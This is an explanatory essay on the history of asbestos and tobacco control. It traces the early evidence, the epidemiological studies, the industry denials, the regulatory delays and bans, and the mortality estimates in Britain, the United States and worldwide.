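Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, wrote in 1898 that asbestos work was one of four dusty trades that were plainly injuring workers. A government doctor had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane also wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive. Such survivors reassured visitors to asbestos factories for decades afterwards. Only statistics on deaths would show what had happened to the others, she wrote, but she did not think inspectors had the time to collect them.

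In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had spent fourteen years in an asbestos factory and was dying of lung disease. The man said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray told a government committee about him in 1906, but added that factories were now said to be doing much more to control dust. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile works. By 1918 some insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

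These early reports justified an investigation more than a ban, since they rested on a few cases and Murray's relied on one patient's memory. The British authorities did not carry out a proper investigation until 1928. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers in asbestos textile factories and published their results in 1930. A quarter had asbestosis. None of those with less than four years in the job had it, but 66 per cent of those with twenty years or more did. Even the 66 per cent was probably too low, because Merewether and Price examined only current workers and so missed anyone who had left through illness.

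Parliament now had the kind of statistics that Deane had wanted, and Britain quickly introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. But the rules applied only to certain processes in factories that made asbestos goods. They did not protect the far larger number of people who cut, fitted and stripped out those goods in shipyards, power stations and buildings, often in thicker dust. Inspectors also enforced the rules weakly, bringing only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

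### The discovery of the cancers

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States reported lung cancer in people with asbestosis during the 1930s and 1940s. Germany accepted the link and began compensating victims in 1943. In 1953 the British asbestos company Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths at its Rochdale factory. Doll found that men exposed for twenty years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The British government did not compensate anyone for lung cancer from asbestos for another thirty years, and then only if the person also had asbestosis.

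Mesothelioma was more alarming because it did not require long exposure. In the asbestos-mining district of South Africa's Cape, a local doctor noticed an unusual number of these normally very rare tumours and sent samples to the pathologist Christopher Wagner. The two men toured the mines and asked families and workmates where each patient had lived and worked. Gee and Greenberg report that these inquiries traced earlier contact with asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some patients had never worked with asbestos and had only played on waste heaps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published the findings in 1960.

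In New York, Irving Selikoff asked an asbestos manufacturer for its staff records, but the company refused. He instead used trade union records to find insulation workers, whom the British rules had left out. Of the 392 with at least twenty years' exposure, 339 (86 per cent) had asbestosis. Their rate of lung cancer was seven times normal. Muriel Newhouse, working independently in London, examined 76 mesothelioma cases in a hospital's files. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of one factory.

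Selikoff and Newhouse presented their findings at a conference in New York in October 1964, and by then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. But at the same conference, researchers reporting a follow-up of Doll's workers in Rochdale said that dust control might have completely eliminated the special risks of the job. Few of the workers hired under the cleaner conditions had been there long enough to develop cancer, so the study could not have detected most of the harm. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Each time conditions improve, managers can blame the known deaths on the old conditions and say the danger has passed, and nobody can prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years.

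Britain's next set of rules, in 1969, limited asbestos in factory air to two million fibres per cubic metre. Officials set this limit to prevent asbestosis and did not take cancer into account. Julian Peto, another epidemiologist, later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis even at the permitted level.

### The bans

Many doctors found the case against a ban persuasive. The medical journal The Lancet wrote in 1967 that it would be ludicrous to outlaw every use of such a valuable and often irreplaceable material, since asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. This greatly underestimated the deaths. The claim that asbestos was often irreplaceable was also doubtful, since many American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had substitutes.

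A British inquiry recommended a ban on blue asbestos in 1979, after manufacturers had already stopped using it. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who was dying of mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months, and the government tightened the limits on asbestos. Britain banned all types from 1999. The European Union adopted a ban that year and gave its members until 2005 to comply. Canada, then a large exporter, challenged France's earlier ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2000, then lost again on appeal in 2001.

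The British control lag is therefore 69 years for asbestosis, counting from Merewether and Price; 44 years for lung cancer, counting from Doll; and 35 years for mesothelioma, counting from the New York conference. Counting from Deane's report would make it 101 years, but that would treat a sound warning as a measurement.

The United States tried to act sooner, with a rule that would have ended most uses of asbestos in stages (EPA 1989). Companies sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the rule because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way of dealing with the risk, as the law then required. *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) gives the agency's own estimate that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later are given less weight, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, which is between $2.2 million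 and $5.4 million per life. EPA's economists had valued a life at $1 million in their study of leaded petrol four years before the rule, and by that measure the asbestos ban would have cost more than the value of the lives it saved.

The part of the ban that survived covered products that American companies had already stopped making (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). According to Rothschild (2024), EPA did not try again for decades to use the same law to prohibit a chemical already on the market.

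American industry nearly gave up asbestos anyway. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, the USGS's yearly summary, reports that consumption of raw fibre fell from 803,000 tons in 1973 to an estimated 150 tons in 2023, and attributes the fall to health concerns, legal liability and newer materials. The Fifth Circuit itself had helped start the lawsuits by ruling for a sick insulation worker in 1973. By 1982 the claims were so large that Johns Manville, the world's biggest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy while still making a profit. Dating American control of asbestos by the law alone would therefore give a misleadingly late date.

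Congress amended the law in 2016 to stop EPA from considering cost when it judges whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) then banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile. The ban on importing raw fibre took effect in May 2024, although American companies had imported none since 2022. Eight plants that made chlorine with asbestos filters got longer to convert, most of them until 2029 and the last until 2036, and one kind of gasket for handling nuclear waste may stay in use until the end of 2037. By the time of the ban, nearly all the asbestos that would ever kill Americans was already in their lungs or their buildings. EPA could put a money value on only some of the cancers that the rule would prevent, and that came to about $6,000 a year.

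The rule has survived legal challenges so far. In June 2025 EPA asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuits while it reconsidered parts of the ban, but it withdrew the request on 7 July (National Law Review, 2025). On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge without ruling on the rule's merits. Writing for the three judges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, Engelhardt (2026) found that the chemical industry, the steelworkers' union and the health groups who wanted a broader ban had all failed to properly show that the rule injured them. According to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, this is the first asbestos ban under the law to survive an appeal.

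Olin, one of the few companies that still used asbestos, may get more time to comply with the ban. It dropped its own lawsuit against the rule in May 2026 and asked EPA for two more years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026). The ban also does not cover asbestos already in buildings, for which EPA plans to propose a separate rule by 3 June 2027.

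### Why the deaths continue

The delay between exposure and death can be written as a sum:

D(t) = Σ E(s) × r(t − s), taken over every year s before t.

D(t) is the number of deaths in year t, E(s) is the amount of exposure in year s, and r(t − s) is the number of deaths that each unit of exposure causes t − s years later. A ban can reduce E from the day it takes effect, but earlier exposures will keep causing deaths for as long as any of the exposed people are alive.

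British industry used asbestos widely from 1950 to 1980, and mesothelioma typically takes at least 30 years to appear, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, published by the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator. Gee and Greenberg reproduce a chart by Peto in which British asbestos imports peak 50 to 60 years before the predicted peak in deaths.

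A simple model assumes equal asbestos exposure in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s and ignores exposure before and after. Suppose each decade's exposure causes 200 deaths a year about 25 years later, 500 a year after 35 years, 900 after both 45 and 55 years, and 600 after 65. Deaths rise at first because the cancer develops slowly, then fall because most of the people exposed have died of other causes. The table adds up the deaths from all three decades' exposure and compares the totals with the actual yearly averages, calculated from the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma mortality statistics by geographical area for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

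| Mesothelioma deaths a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2014 | 2015–2024 | 2025–2034 | 2035–2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From exposure in the 1950s | 900 | 900 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| From exposure in the 1960s | 500 | 900 | 900 | 600 | 0 |
| From exposure in the 1970s | 200 | 500 | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Total in the simple version | 1,600 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Actual average | 1,638 | 2,318 | 2,411 | | |

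The risks are round numbers chosen to fit the actual deaths, so the close match is not evidence that they are right. The figures in the last two columns are probably too low, because people also breathed asbestos after 1980. Tonnes imported are only a rough guide to exposure. The Health and Safety Executive attributes much of the disease among former building workers to one product, a fireproof board containing brown asbestos, which carpenters sawed by hand.

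If Britain had banned asbestos at the start of 1970 and exposure had stopped at once, it would have prevented the 31,000 deaths in the third row of the table. The ban would have saved no lives in its first 25 years and only 2,000 by the end of 2004, and nearly half of the lives saved would be saved after today. The actual ban, in 1999, does not change any of the numbers in the table.

In Great Britain, 27,870 people died of mesothelioma between 1981 and 2004, and 47,281 died of it between 2005 and 2024, even though asbestos was banned for the whole of the second period. Yearly deaths levelled off at around 2,500 in the 2010s, ten times the number in the early 1970s, and had fallen to 2,146 by 2024. That fall was mainly due to tighter controls and declining use of asbestos in the 1970s and 1980s. Studies of fibres in people's lungs indicate that exposure dropped quickly in the 1970s and probably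 kept dropping in the 1980s.

Deaths among men began to fall first, probably because the heaviest exposures, in trades such as shipbuilding, ended earliest. The regulator does not expect a clear fall among women until the late 2020s. Only about a third of the women who developed mesothelioma in the 2000s had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Many of the others probably breathed fibres in ordinary buildings, where much of the asbestos remains. Exposure therefore continued after 1999, and the number of deaths after 2040 will depend partly on how carefully people maintain and demolish those buildings.

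### What an earlier Dutch ban would have saved

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Its health ministry expected asbestos to kill or sicken 52,600 people between 1969 and 2030, and to cost 67 billion guilders. A 1999 study by H. Heerings, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of those people and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. On those figures, each of the 28 years of delay led to about 1,200 more people falling ill or dying.

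Heerings chose 1965 because experts widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma by then, so the estimate does not rely on hindsight about the science. But it depends on the ministry's forecast and on whether a ban in 1965 would actually have stopped exposure. Heerings did the study for Greenpeace, a campaigning organisation, and Gee and Greenberg do not explain how Heerings arrived at the saving. The result is plausible if about two-thirds of the harmful exposure in the Netherlands came after 1965, which fits the pattern in Europe, where asbestos imports peaked in the mid-1970s. The financial savings are less certain, because some users would have had to buy substitutes that were more expensive or worse in 1965 than they later became.

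Even on this estimate, 18,600 people would still have fallen ill after a prompt ban. Their illnesses count as avertable harm only if knowledge of the hazard is dated to before 1965.

### How many people die now, and how much asbestos is still mined

Estimates of yearly deaths differ mainly because doctors can recognise only some deaths caused by asbestos. Mesothelioma has few other causes, so officials can count it from death certificates. A lung cancer caused by asbestos looks much like one caused by smoking, so statisticians have to estimate the number. The Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) assumes roughly one such lung cancer for every mesothelioma. Adding the 503 people whose death certificates mentioned asbestosis in 2024, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), brings the British total to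 about 5,000 a year. With two lung cancers for each mesothelioma, the total would be nearly 7,000.

Safety+Health's *EPA delays proposed rule on asbestos, says it needs more information* (2026) quotes US campaigners' claim that more than 40,000 Americans die of asbestos each year. At the British rate, the figure would be about 25,000. The higher number may still be right, but only if Americans were more heavily exposed than Britons or have more lung cancers for each mesothelioma. Worldwide totals are even less certain, because they also depend on guesses about exposure in countries where few patients get a diagnosis.

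Mining continues on a large scale. Flanagan's summary puts world production in 2025 at 960,000 tons, against consumption of about 2 million in 2000:

| Country | Estimated production in 2025 (metric tons) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 310,000 |
| China | 250,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 150,000 |

The Russian figure of 310,000 tons is almost certainly too low. Kazan-Allen, who campaigns for a worldwide ban, notes in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) that Russia's two mining companies averaged about 715,000 tonnes a year in the five years before 2024. An informed source she does not name told her that newer data showed Russia producing at its usual level and that the apparent fall was "a bit of a mirage". The previous year's summary, USGS's *Asbestos* (2025), put Russian output at 600,000 tons. Replacing 310,000 with either 600,000 or 715,000 brings the world total for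 2025 to between 1.25 and 1.4 million tons, about the same as ten years ago.

Brazil's share comes from a mine that still operates, although the country's supreme court ruled in 2017 that extracting, selling and using asbestos was unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. The state where the mine is located has passed a law allowing it to operate for five more years, but that period begins only when the company agrees to a closure plan. Most of the world's asbestos now goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. A builder who first breathes dust from one of these roofs in 2025 is unlikely to develop mesothelioma before 2055.

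## How far has tobacco been brought under control since 1950?

Governments have greatly reduced smoking, but almost none has banned tobacco, so, unlike leaded petrol and asbestos, it has no date at which it came under control. The share of American adults who smoke has fallen by nearly three-quarters since the mid-1960s. Worldwide, about 1.2 billion people still use tobacco, and it kills more than seven million a year. Scientists had good evidence in 1950 that cigarettes cause lung cancer and had answered the main objections by 1959. The cigarette companies kept disputing the link in public for decades, although some of their own scientists accepted it.

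### The hospital studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others blamed exhaust fumes or the tar on new roads, and according to Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill expected to find the same when they began their research in London in 1948. Doll was the epidemiologist who later studied the Rochdale asbestos workers.

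They ran a *case-control study*, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. German researchers had already published two such studies of smoking, in 1939 and 1943. English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to Jha's *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020).

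Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported on 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals. For each one, an interviewer also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital, who did not have cancer. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. Nearly all the men did, so the difference lay in the few who did not:

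| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Without cancer | 622 | 27 |

The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 14, which for a rare disease is close to how many times smoking multiplies the risk. Doll and Hill did not report this ratio because statisticians had not yet worked out how to interpret it. They did estimate that, compared with non-smokers, the risk was about 19 times as high for people who smoked around 10 cigarettes a day, 26 times for 20 and 49 times for 35. They called these estimates speculative because they had to guess the smoking habits of Londoners from those of hospital patients.

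Ernest Wynder, an American medical student, and Evarts Graham, a leading chest surgeon, had published a similar study a few months earlier. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 per cent were non-smokers and 51.2 per cent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other male patients of the same ages, 14.6 per cent were non-smokers and 19.1 per cent smoked more than 20 a day.

The most serious worry about the London study was that the interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer and might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But they had also questioned 209 patients who they thought had lung cancer but whom the hospitals had misdiagnosed. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients' recorded smoking habits would have resembled those of the lung cancer patients. They matched those of the patients without lung cancer instead.

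Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. They wrote that they could not think of a third factor that might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease 20 to 50 years later. Many doctors were unconvinced. Thun says this was partly because most of them smoked, as did Doll, Hill and Graham. Graham gave up in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### Fifty years of British doctors

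A case-control study depends on sick people's memories. A *cohort study* avoids this by recording people's habits first and then tracking who falls ill. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace through the medical register, and about 40,000 replied.

Within four and a half years, 84 of the male doctors aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer. The yearly death rate from the disease per 100,000 was 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. Doctors who had given up smoking had lower rates than those who continued, especially if they had stopped at least ten years before.

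Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005) followed the 34,439 men until November 2001 and, in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, compared their deaths with 13 cancers that the World Health Organization's cancer agency believed smoking could cause in men. Eleven were clearly more common among smokers, and the other two caused too few deaths to tell. The 638 deaths from other cancers, for which the agency had found little or inconsistent evidence, showed no link with smoking. This counts against the idea that smokers were simply unhealthy people who would have had more of every disease.

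The same team reported in 2004 that men who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger on average than men who had never smoked. Stopping at 60 gained back about three of those years, stopping at 50 about six, and stopping at 30 nearly all of them. Studies in the 1950s could not have measured this and understated the danger of lifelong smoking. The risk in middle age is much higher for people who started smoking in early adulthood, and many older smokers in 1950 had taken up cigarettes later in life or smoked fewer of them when young.

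### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's answer

Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of his time and a founder of modern genetics, thought genes could be the third factor that Doll and Hill had failed to find. In letters to the British Medical Journal in 1957 and to Nature in 1958, he argued that some people might inherit both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then get lung cancer more often even if smoking were harmless. The studies could not rule this out directly because nobody had assigned people to smoke at random.

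Fisher offered evidence from German twins. Smoking habits clearly differed in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins (24 per cent) and in 16 of 31 pairs of non-identical twins (52 per cent), who share only about half of their varying genes. This suggested that genes influence smoking, which later research has confirmed, but it was not evidence about lung cancer. Fisher also pointed out that patients in the London study who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not. He asked how smoke could cause a lung disease if drawing it into the lungs made no difference. Doll and Hill had reported this result and could not explain it. Larger American studies later found higher risks among people who inhaled deeply.

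Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers, but his objection was still serious. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Wynder, answered it in 1959 by working out how strong the effect of such a gene would have to be.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Smokers will then appear to have this many times the risk of non-smokers:

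apparent risk ratio = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

If 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers carry the gene, and it multiplies risk by 10, the ratio is 4.8. The ratio rises to 8.3 if the gene multiplies risk by 100, and to 8.9 if it multiplies risk by 1,000. It never goes above p₁/p₀, which is 9 here, however dangerous the gene is. To explain a ninefold risk, a gene would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

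The heaviest smokers among the British doctors died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers. For Fisher's gene to explain that difference, no more than about 4 per cent of non-smokers could have carried it, even if every one of the heaviest smokers did. It would also have had to be more common at each step from light to heavy smoking. Nobody had evidence of a gene so closely tied to smoking, and Fisher's own twin data made one unlikely, since nearly a quarter of the identical pairs had different smoking habits despite sharing all their genes.

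This calculation does not prove that smoking causes cancer, because a sufficiently extreme gene could still account for the link. Cornfield and his colleagues therefore added facts that the gene would also have to explain. Lung cancer had risen steeply within a few decades, far too fast for a population's genes to change. People who quit smoking lowered their risk, although their genes stayed the same. Tobacco tar also caused tumours in animals. When Wynder and Graham painted it on the skin of mice for more than a year, about half developed growths, some of them cancerous.

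In 2008 geneticists found a stretch of DNA that affects both how heavily people smoke and how likely they are to get lung cancer. Each copy of the riskier version raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30 per cent, at least partly because carriers smoke more. Fisher had guessed correctly that such genes exist, but their effect is far too weak to explain smokers' higher risk of lung cancer.

### What the companies said and what they knew

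In mid-December 1953, after magazines had publicised the mouse experiments, the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and sought help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that they regarded people's health as their first responsibility. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," they wrote. They also promised to pay for independent research, and set up a committee to fund it.

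Decades later, lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal papers. In early 1953, eleven months before the *Frank Statement*, the chemist Claude Teague had surveyed published research for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and written that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British industry scientists toured American laboratories and tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, another American company, wrote that the firm was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The same company used the words "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo on its public relations strategy.

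The companies had little evidence about cancer that outside scientists lacked, and Teague had relied entirely on published work. The papers are damaging because they show that people inside the industry accepted the evidence while their employers told customers the link was unproven. The companies' own research on nicotine was ahead of what outsiders knew. Yet in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a committee of Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

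It is hard to say how many people the campaign kept smoking. American cigarette consumption per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose to its all-time peak in 1963. Filter cigarettes, which many smokers wrongly believed to be safe, spread during the same years and probably account for part of the rise.

### From warnings to court judgments

Doctors' organisations and health officials endorsed the evidence against smoking in the early 1960s. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962. In the United States, Surgeon General Luther Terry asked a committee to review about 7,000 scientific articles, and released its findings on Saturday 11 January 1964 so that the Sunday newspapers would cover them.

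The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study of how it reached that judgment, reports a pooled odds ratio of 5.4 across 25 case-control studies. In seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. Two studies by the American Tobacco Company had found no extra deaths among its workers, many of whom smoked heavily. The committee set these aside because the studies compared workers, who were fit enough to hold a job, with the general population, which includes the sick, and did not record which workers smoked.

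Stronger measures followed slowly. In the United States, cigarette packets carried a mild health warning from 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from television and radio in 1971. California began the first statewide tobacco control programme in 1988. According to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009. That was 45 years after Terry's committee reported. Cigarette taxes rose over the same period, and many states and cities banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

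The courts acted even later. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, which wanted to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising, and to close the research council that had grown out of the 1954 committee. They passed much of the cost on to smokers through higher prices, which reduced smoking but also allowed the companies to stay profitable.

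The US government also sued cigarette companies, under a law written mainly to fight organised crime. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the main companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. She found that they had lied about the diseases smoking causes, addiction and the harm from second-hand smoke. They had also marketed cigarettes to young people while denying it, and had sold "light" brands as safer when they knew that smokers made up for the lower nicotine by inhaling more. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

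The penalties were modest because the appeals court had already barred the government from taking back past profits, for which it had sought $280 billion. Kessler could order only measures to prevent future fraud, such as advertisements in which the companies admitted the truth. After years of argument over the wording, the advertisements began to appear in November 2017, nearly 64 years after the *Frank Statement*.

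The main international treaty on tobacco is the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which countries adopted in May 2003 and took effect in February 2005. Its members agree to restrict advertising, protect people from smoke indoors and use taxes to discourage smoking. WHO (2025) counts 182 countries and the European Union as parties. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it. The treaty does not require any country to ban tobacco.

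### American deaths suffered and averted

The best-known estimate of tobacco control's effect comes from a 2014 US study by the biostatistician Theodore Holford and colleagues. They estimated that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8.0 million early deaths, about 31 per cent of the 25.7 million that would otherwise have occurred.

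The 17.7 million people really did die, though the researchers had to estimate how many deaths were due to smoking. The 8.0 million averted deaths come from comparing the real country with an imaginary one in which control never happened. Holford and colleagues built the comparison in four steps:

1. They used national health surveys from 1965 to 2009 to work out, for Americans born in each year since 1864, how likely people were to start smoking and to quit at each age.
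2. They replaced the later rates with those from before the era of tobacco control and calculated how many current, former and never smokers there would then have been.
3. They applied the death rates of each group to the real population and to the imaginary one.
4. They subtracted the real deaths from the imaginary ones.

An invented example shows the last two steps. Suppose that, among 1,000 people of the same age, 3 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers die in a year. If 150 of them smoke, 13 people die. If 400 smoke, 18 die, so reducing the number of smokers from 400 to 150 averts five deaths.

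The result depends mainly on the second step. *Cigarette smoking focus* (Holford, 2024) describes this step as keeping the rates of starting and quitting smoking at their levels before 1964. An earlier account of the method, *Development of the Counterfactual Smoking Histories* (Holford and Clark, 2012), continued the pattern from before 1955. Starting from 1955 gives tobacco control credit for people who quit after reading about the first studies in newspapers, years before the government acted.

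Either version also attributes every later change in smoking to tobacco control. Some Americans would surely have quit once they knew the danger, even without taxes, smoking bans or advertising rules. The estimate of 8.0 million is reasonable if "tobacco control" includes spreading the scientific evidence, but too high by an unknown amount if it means only government policy.

The benefits of tobacco control came late. *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014), from the University of Michigan, quotes Holford as saying that control averted 11 per cent of early deaths in the first decade and 48 per cent between 2004 and 2012. Deaths from smoking follow changes in the number of smokers by about 16 years. The lag is much longer for asbestos, because quitting smoking begins to lower the risk, whereas someone who leaves an asbestos factory still has the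 fibres in their lungs.

Tobacco control looks less successful when compared with a complete end to smoking. Holford and Clark also modelled what would have happened if every American had stopped smoking after the 1964 report. Using their scenario, Moolgavkar and colleagues estimated in 2012 that tobacco control had averted about 800,000 lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2000, roughly a third of the 2.5 million that a complete end to smoking would have averted. If the hazard counts as known from 1964, the other two-thirds are avertable harm. Some of those deaths could not have been prevented in practice, because no government could have made about 50 million addicted people stop overnight.

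### The worldwide toll

The usual estimate is that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. It comes from work by the Oxford epidemiologist Richard Peto and the Australian health statistician Alan Lopez, and the World Health Organization has repeated it widely. Death certificates seldom mention smoking, so Peto, Lopez and colleagues estimated the deaths from lung cancer rates. Few non-smokers get lung cancer, so a country's rate shows roughly how much its people have smoked in the past. From this they estimated the share of deaths from heart disease, bronchitis and other illnesses that smoking had caused. They halved the extra risk for most of those diseases in case something else was partly to blame.

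They published detailed results for richer countries in a 1994 book, which Kinlen (1996), in the review *Mortality from smoking in developed countries 1950-2000*, called "a unique and authoritative record". They estimated about 60 million deaths in those countries between 1950 and 2000, including a projection for the last few years. The rest of the 100 million is a rougher allowance for earlier decades and for poorer countries, where the statistics were much worse, and the overall total could easily be wrong by tens of millions. But the best-documented part falls entirely after 1950, so most of the century's deaths from tobacco probably came after Doll and Hill published.

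Tobacco now kills more people each year than it did on average in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's recent estimates are between seven and eight million deaths a year, including more than a million from secondhand smoke. About 480,000 of these deaths occur in the United States, where they make up nearly one in five of all deaths.

Deaths can stay high while smoking declines because of the delay between smoking and death and because the world's population is growing. WHO estimates that the age-adjusted share of people aged 15 and over who use tobacco fell from 33.1 per cent in 2000 to 19.5 per cent in 2024. The number of users fell much less, from 1.38 billion to 1.2 billion. If the rate had stayed at its 2000 level, there would now be nearly 2 billion users.

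| Share using tobacco (per cent) | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.8 | 41.4 | 32.5 |
| Women | 16.5 | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| Men, South-East Asia | 70.1 | 54.1 | 37.4 |
| Men, Western Pacific (includes China and Indonesia) | 51.9 | 47.8 | 43.3 |
| Women, Europe | 22.3 | 19.6 | 17.4 |

The estimates for the latest year are partly extrapolated. WHO drew on 2,034 national surveys, but only four surveys from 2024 were available when it closed its database. Governments had aimed to cut the share of people who use tobacco by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and WHO expected a cut of 27 per cent. It found tobacco use rising in 12 countries.

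*WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a press release carried by the Pan American Health Organization, also gives the first global estimate of e-cigarette use. More than 100 million people use e-cigarettes, including at least 15 million aged 13 to 15. WHO leaves them out of its count of 1.2 billion tobacco users because e-cigarettes contain no tobacco. E-cigarettes are probably much less dangerous than cigarettes, because nothing burns, and they help some smokers quit. But they have been popular for less than twenty years, which is too short a time to measure their effect on diseases that develop as slowly as lung cancer.

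### Choice and addiction

Smokers buy and light their own cigarettes, and since the 1960s most have had some idea of the danger. Many people therefore think that governments should inform smokers and tax them but not stop them. Drivers, by contrast, did not choose to put lead in children's blood, and most asbestos workers did not know what they were breathing. Leaded petrol and asbestos were also easier to give up, because a driver hardly notices a change of fuel additive and a builder can use another kind of board, while a smoker wants the cigarette itself.

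Nicotine addiction weakens the argument that smokers choose the risk. Nearly nine in ten Americans who smoke daily first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, before they could legally buy one in most of the country, and most adult smokers say they want to stop. Secondhand smoke, which people do not choose to breathe, causes about 41,000 of the 480,000 deaths from smoking in the United States each year, according to *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*.

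A sudden ban would also leave hundreds of millions of addicted people looking for an illegal supply. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004, but smuggling persisted. The government lifted the ban during the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials feared that smugglers would bring the virus in from India.

Most governments have tried to make smoking more expensive, less convenient and less respectable, and in some countries this has worked well. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80 per cent of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30 per cent in 2005. In the United States, the share of adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to 11.5 per cent in 2021. *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* reports that cigarette consumption per person there fell by 69 per cent between 1965 and 2014, an even faster decline than in the share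 of adults who smoke.

### Bans by date of birth

A few governments are now trying to end sales without taking cigarettes away from existing smokers. Under a *generational ban*, shops may never sell tobacco to anyone born after a fixed date, so the minimum legal age for buying it in effect rises by a year every year.

New Zealand passed the first national law of this kind in December 2022. It would have barred sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, cut the number of shops selling tobacco by about 90 per cent and removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed these measures in early 2024, before any had taken effect. Ministers said the measures would encourage smuggling, and they had also counted on tobacco tax revenue to help pay for tax cuts.

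On 1 November 2025, the Maldives became the first country to put a generational ban into force. It forbids anyone born in 2007 or later, including tourists, to buy or use tobacco.

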